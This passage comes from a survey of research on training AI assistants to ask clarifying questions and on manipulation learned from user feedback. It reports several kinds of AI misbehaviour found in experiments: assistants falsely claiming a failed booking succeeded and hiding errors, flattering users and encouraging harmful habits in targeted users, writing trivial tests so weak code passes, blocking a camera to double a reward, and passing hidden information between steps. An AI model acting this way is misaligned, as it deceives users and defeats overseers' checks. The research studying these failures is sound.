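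Handing over an action avoids the problem of wording, and it requires the mentor to act rather than approve a plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who only steps in when something looks wrong may not recognise that a complicated series of actions is dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. But a mentor who takes over doesn't learn why the agent stopped, so the warehouse operator who couldn't see the collapsed bracket might take the controls and send the robot to the same shelf.

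## Language-model assistants trained on the next reply

Most of the designs so far exist only as mathematics or in small grid worlds, but companies already train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare possible replies to the same message. *Position* (2026), which calls for assistants that serve people's long-term well-being, argues that such short-term feedback pushes assistants towards pleasing answers.

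The two incentives have counterparts in the training of these assistants, even though the assistants are not explicit value learners like Dewey's agent. Rewards can make an assistant more or less likely to ask questions or to try to influence the person who gives the ratings.

Suppose the family asks a chat assistant to write to their relatives about the attic, but doesn't mention whether the papers will stay. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for three ways the assistant could begin.

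| First reply | Family's rating of that reply | Family's rating at the end | Score by what the family wanted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, and writes the letter | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks whether the papers will stay | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Argues for clearing the attic, then writes a letter to match | 4 | 9 | 5 |

A reward for the first reply favours guessing, because a question gives the family nothing yet. A reward for the whole conversation gives the question credit for the good letter that follows, but it gives the argument even more credit, because a family persuaded of the assistant's view is pleased with the letter. Only the reward in the last column ranks the question highest, and designers can use it only if they know what the family wanted before the conversation. Experimenters know this in a simulation because they choose what the simulated user wants.

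### Questions that pay off later

Language models often guess what an ambiguous request means. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is because raters see only the next reply and prefer a complete answer, even a presumptuous one, to a question. They tried ranking questions by the answers that follow. Simulated users, each with a particular answer in mind, reply to the model's question, and the model then answers. The question ranks higher the more often these answers match what the users wanted. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer ranks higher.

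They tested this on short factual questions with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the wanted answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
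| Always asks, then trained with a reward for the single reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on the answers that follow | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, then trained on the answers that follow | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in how the experimenters ranked the questions, so looking ahead produced better questions. But both models always ask, so this comparison can't show whether looking ahead makes a model more willing to ask.

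The model in the last row can choose whether to ask. With Llama 2, it asked 12% of the time before training on later answers and 56% afterwards. The increases were smaller for Llama 3 (40% to 57%) and Gemma (43% to 61%). Zhang and colleagues did not train this model on single-reply preferences for comparison, so their explanation of why assistants rarely ask is plausible but untested. Raters may also like direct answers, in which case showing them another turn would not remove all of the bias.

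The Llama 2 version was only slightly better than random at choosing when to ask. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices that asked equally often. Better clarifying questions also raised scores on unambiguous questions, so part of the improvement may come from hints by the simulated user, which has access to the right answer. The experimenters did discard replies that contained the answer.

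Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by continuing the conversation with a simulated user for a few turns and judging how it goes. The reward is based on how closely the result matches a reference solution, minus a penalty for length, plus an engagement score that another language model assigns.

One of their examples shows how the horizon affects a single choice. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives finished code based on several assumptions the user never made, and the other asks about those details first. A reward for immediate helpfulness favours the finished code. A reward for immediate success gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Adding efficiency and engagement to the reward slightly favours the question, and looking two or three turns ahead favours it strongly.

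Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on coding conversations, then tested it on answering questions about a text.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 before this training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The trained model asks roughly three times as often in both cases. It distinguishes between them better, with the gap growing from 7 percentage points to 25, but it also asks more than a quarter of the people whose questions were already clear.

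In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well. People took longer with that model than with CollabLLM, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions.

The main experiments do not measure manipulation, and the reward only partly protects against it. A model can't raise its task score by talking the simulated user into wanting something else, because the reference solution stays the same. The engagement score has no such reference, so flattery might raise it. Higher satisfaction among real users doesn't rule out manipulation, because people may also be satisfied with an assistant that pleases them without helping them.

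These questions also concern the details of a task rather than values. An assistant that asks which word-splitting tool to use has already accepted the job. It might ask many such questions about the family's letter without ever asking whether the family wants the attic cleared.

### Influence learned from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model learns when its reward is the user's rating. They repeatedly let a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters talk to simulated users, then trained it to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

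In one setting, users with a harmful habit rated encouragement highly, and the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme, and to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice when a user was undecided. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

The model replied only once in two of the four settings and twice in the other two, so manipulation does not need a long horizon. Flattery can earn a good rating immediately. Training on the next reply can therefore discourage questions while still rewarding influence.

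Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. Training was unstable at that length, and they attribute the result to a weak training method. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve, but their experiments don't show this.

Another setting shows why counting questions can mislead. A user asked the model to book a trip, the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the problem, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked the user for more information. A count of clarifying questions would include this one, even though the answer could not help with the booking and the question hid the failure.

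Knowing more about a user can also help a model manipulate them. Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which only 2% of the users with harmful habits rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from background information in the conversation. It encouraged their habits and gave the other users appropriate advice. An assistant that was good at asking questions might collect this information itself, but the researchers did not test this.

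Countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, was not very effective. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change.

All the users were simulated, and parts of the settings were unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and risky choices led to pleasant experiences that raised later ratings. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge from ordinary training, not to estimate how common it is.

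### A shorter horizon as a safeguard

Shortening the horizon can still prevent manipulation that takes several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The agent gets no credit for what actually happens afterwards, but it can learn to prepare for the future in ways the overseer understands.

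In the first MONA experiment, a Gemini model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. An automatic judge checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces the earlier choice of tests, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its poor code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it never saw.

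This resembles the manipulating assistant in the attic, which chose w because w made a high score easier to get. The programming model also writes part of the standard used to judge its later work. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier steps, so the experiment is good evidence that the horizon caused the difference.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon further on a small grid, based on one of Armstrong's examples. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box going in. With a long horizon, the agent blocks the camera with a box, then pushes both boxes in for double the reward. A fully short-sighted agent pushes in only one box, as intended, when the overseer gives it good advice. If the overseer's estimates are poor, the agent needs a longer horizon to push in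 even one box, but if the horizon is too long, it blocks the camera again.

However, an agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that baffled experts and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They write that agents trained with MONA will, almost by definition, get less reward than those trained the ordinary way, and in 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

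They did not test whether an agent trained this way asks questions, but the method suggests when it would. In the family's letter example, the question scores 4 and the guess 5, so the agent asks only if the overseer expects the question to be worth at least 1 point more later on. An overseer who thinks ahead could give the question that extra credit, but if the overseer prefers complete answers, the agent would never discover for itself that asking leads to better letters.

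MONA also does not prevent manipulation within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. However, it still has an incentive to control its current approval, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA would not have prevented the flattering replies that Williams and colleagues observed in one-turn conversations, because they are this kind of problem.

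It also matters where the overseer's foresight comes from. In a task with simulated loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to pass hidden information from its first step to its second, and MONA prevented this. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of a model finish the task. The model passed hidden information again, because the first step again earned credit for its actual effect on the second.

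CollabLLM also computes its reward by simulating later turns of the conversation and scoring the result. This is how a question earns credit, but where the score depends on the user's or a judge's impression, a remark that makes the user easier to please would earn credit too. Comparing the result with a fixed reference limits this danger, but most real conversations have no reference.

### An assistant that watches instead of asking

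An assistance game also looks ahead, but its reward depends on the person's goal rather than their ratings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to play such a game, helping a person build a house from blocks in a world modelled on Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan for the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier games of this kind. Both players earn a point for every block that brings the house closer to the plan and lose one for every wrong change.

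The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and searches through possible futures to choose its own actions. It can only wait, move, place a block or break one, so it cannot ask questions and has to infer the plan from what the person does. When the person outlines a foundation, the assistant digs it out. When it has built the walls too high and the person breaks a block, it removes the other blocks at that height.

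An assistant could seek information even with these actions, for example by placing a block it is unsure about to see whether the person removes it. Laidlaw and colleagues' main experiments show that their assistant learns from corrections, but they don't test whether it ever deliberately seeks them.

With the assistant's help, a simulated builder needed 158 actions instead of 200 and finished 80% of the house instead of 71%. The assistant built 27% of it. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert.

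A standard reinforcement-learning method did badly in the same game. Its early guesses about where to put blocks were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. It had the same uncertainty about the plan and the same reasons to reduce it. So in a complex setting, a system may not learn about the goal even when its reward makes learning about it worthwhile.

The experiment couldn't have detected any attempt to change what the person wants, because the plan is fixed before the game starts. Laidlaw and colleagues do note a danger in one variant, which rewards the assistant only for the blocks it places. That assistant might gain by stopping the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

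In a proposed version for language models, the actions are messages, and another model judges the result against a task description that the assistant can't see. The prediction is that this assistant will ask clarifying questions and have less reason to deceive, since fooling the user would not fool the judge. The setup requires someone to write down what the user wants before the conversation begins.

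### Asking and manipulation in separate tests

A brief search found no 2026 work that measures both asking and manipulation in the same model. Recent methods for training models to ask questions are assigning credit to those questions more precisely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for each question to the usual reward for the final answer. A fixed reference model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the difference is the question's reward. This is close to a bonus for information about what the family wanted, because a reply that makes the correct answer seem less likely lowers the reward.

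*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) combines an immediate reward for the information a question elicits with an estimate of the question's value later in the conversation. A question that elicits nothing incurs a penalty for the wasted turn. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests whether models ask useful questions and stop at the right time. Some models often identify what the user wants but still score poorly on it, because they take too many turns or incur other penalties.

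*CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation over several turns of conversation. When the experimenters instruct an assistant to push the user towards a particular result, it tends to use emotional pressure that weakens the user's resistance. Some manipulation also occurs without such instructions. These results concern how a model behaves under different instructions, so they can't show whether training it to ask what people want would make it more manipulative.

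A direct test would train one model with several horizons and record what its users want before they talk to it. The test could then measure how much the model's questions reveal about what users want, and how often users end up wanting something else. The second measure would need careful interpretation, because an honest question can also change someone's mind. The first would identify uninformative questions like the one in the booking experiment, from which the model learned nothing it could use.
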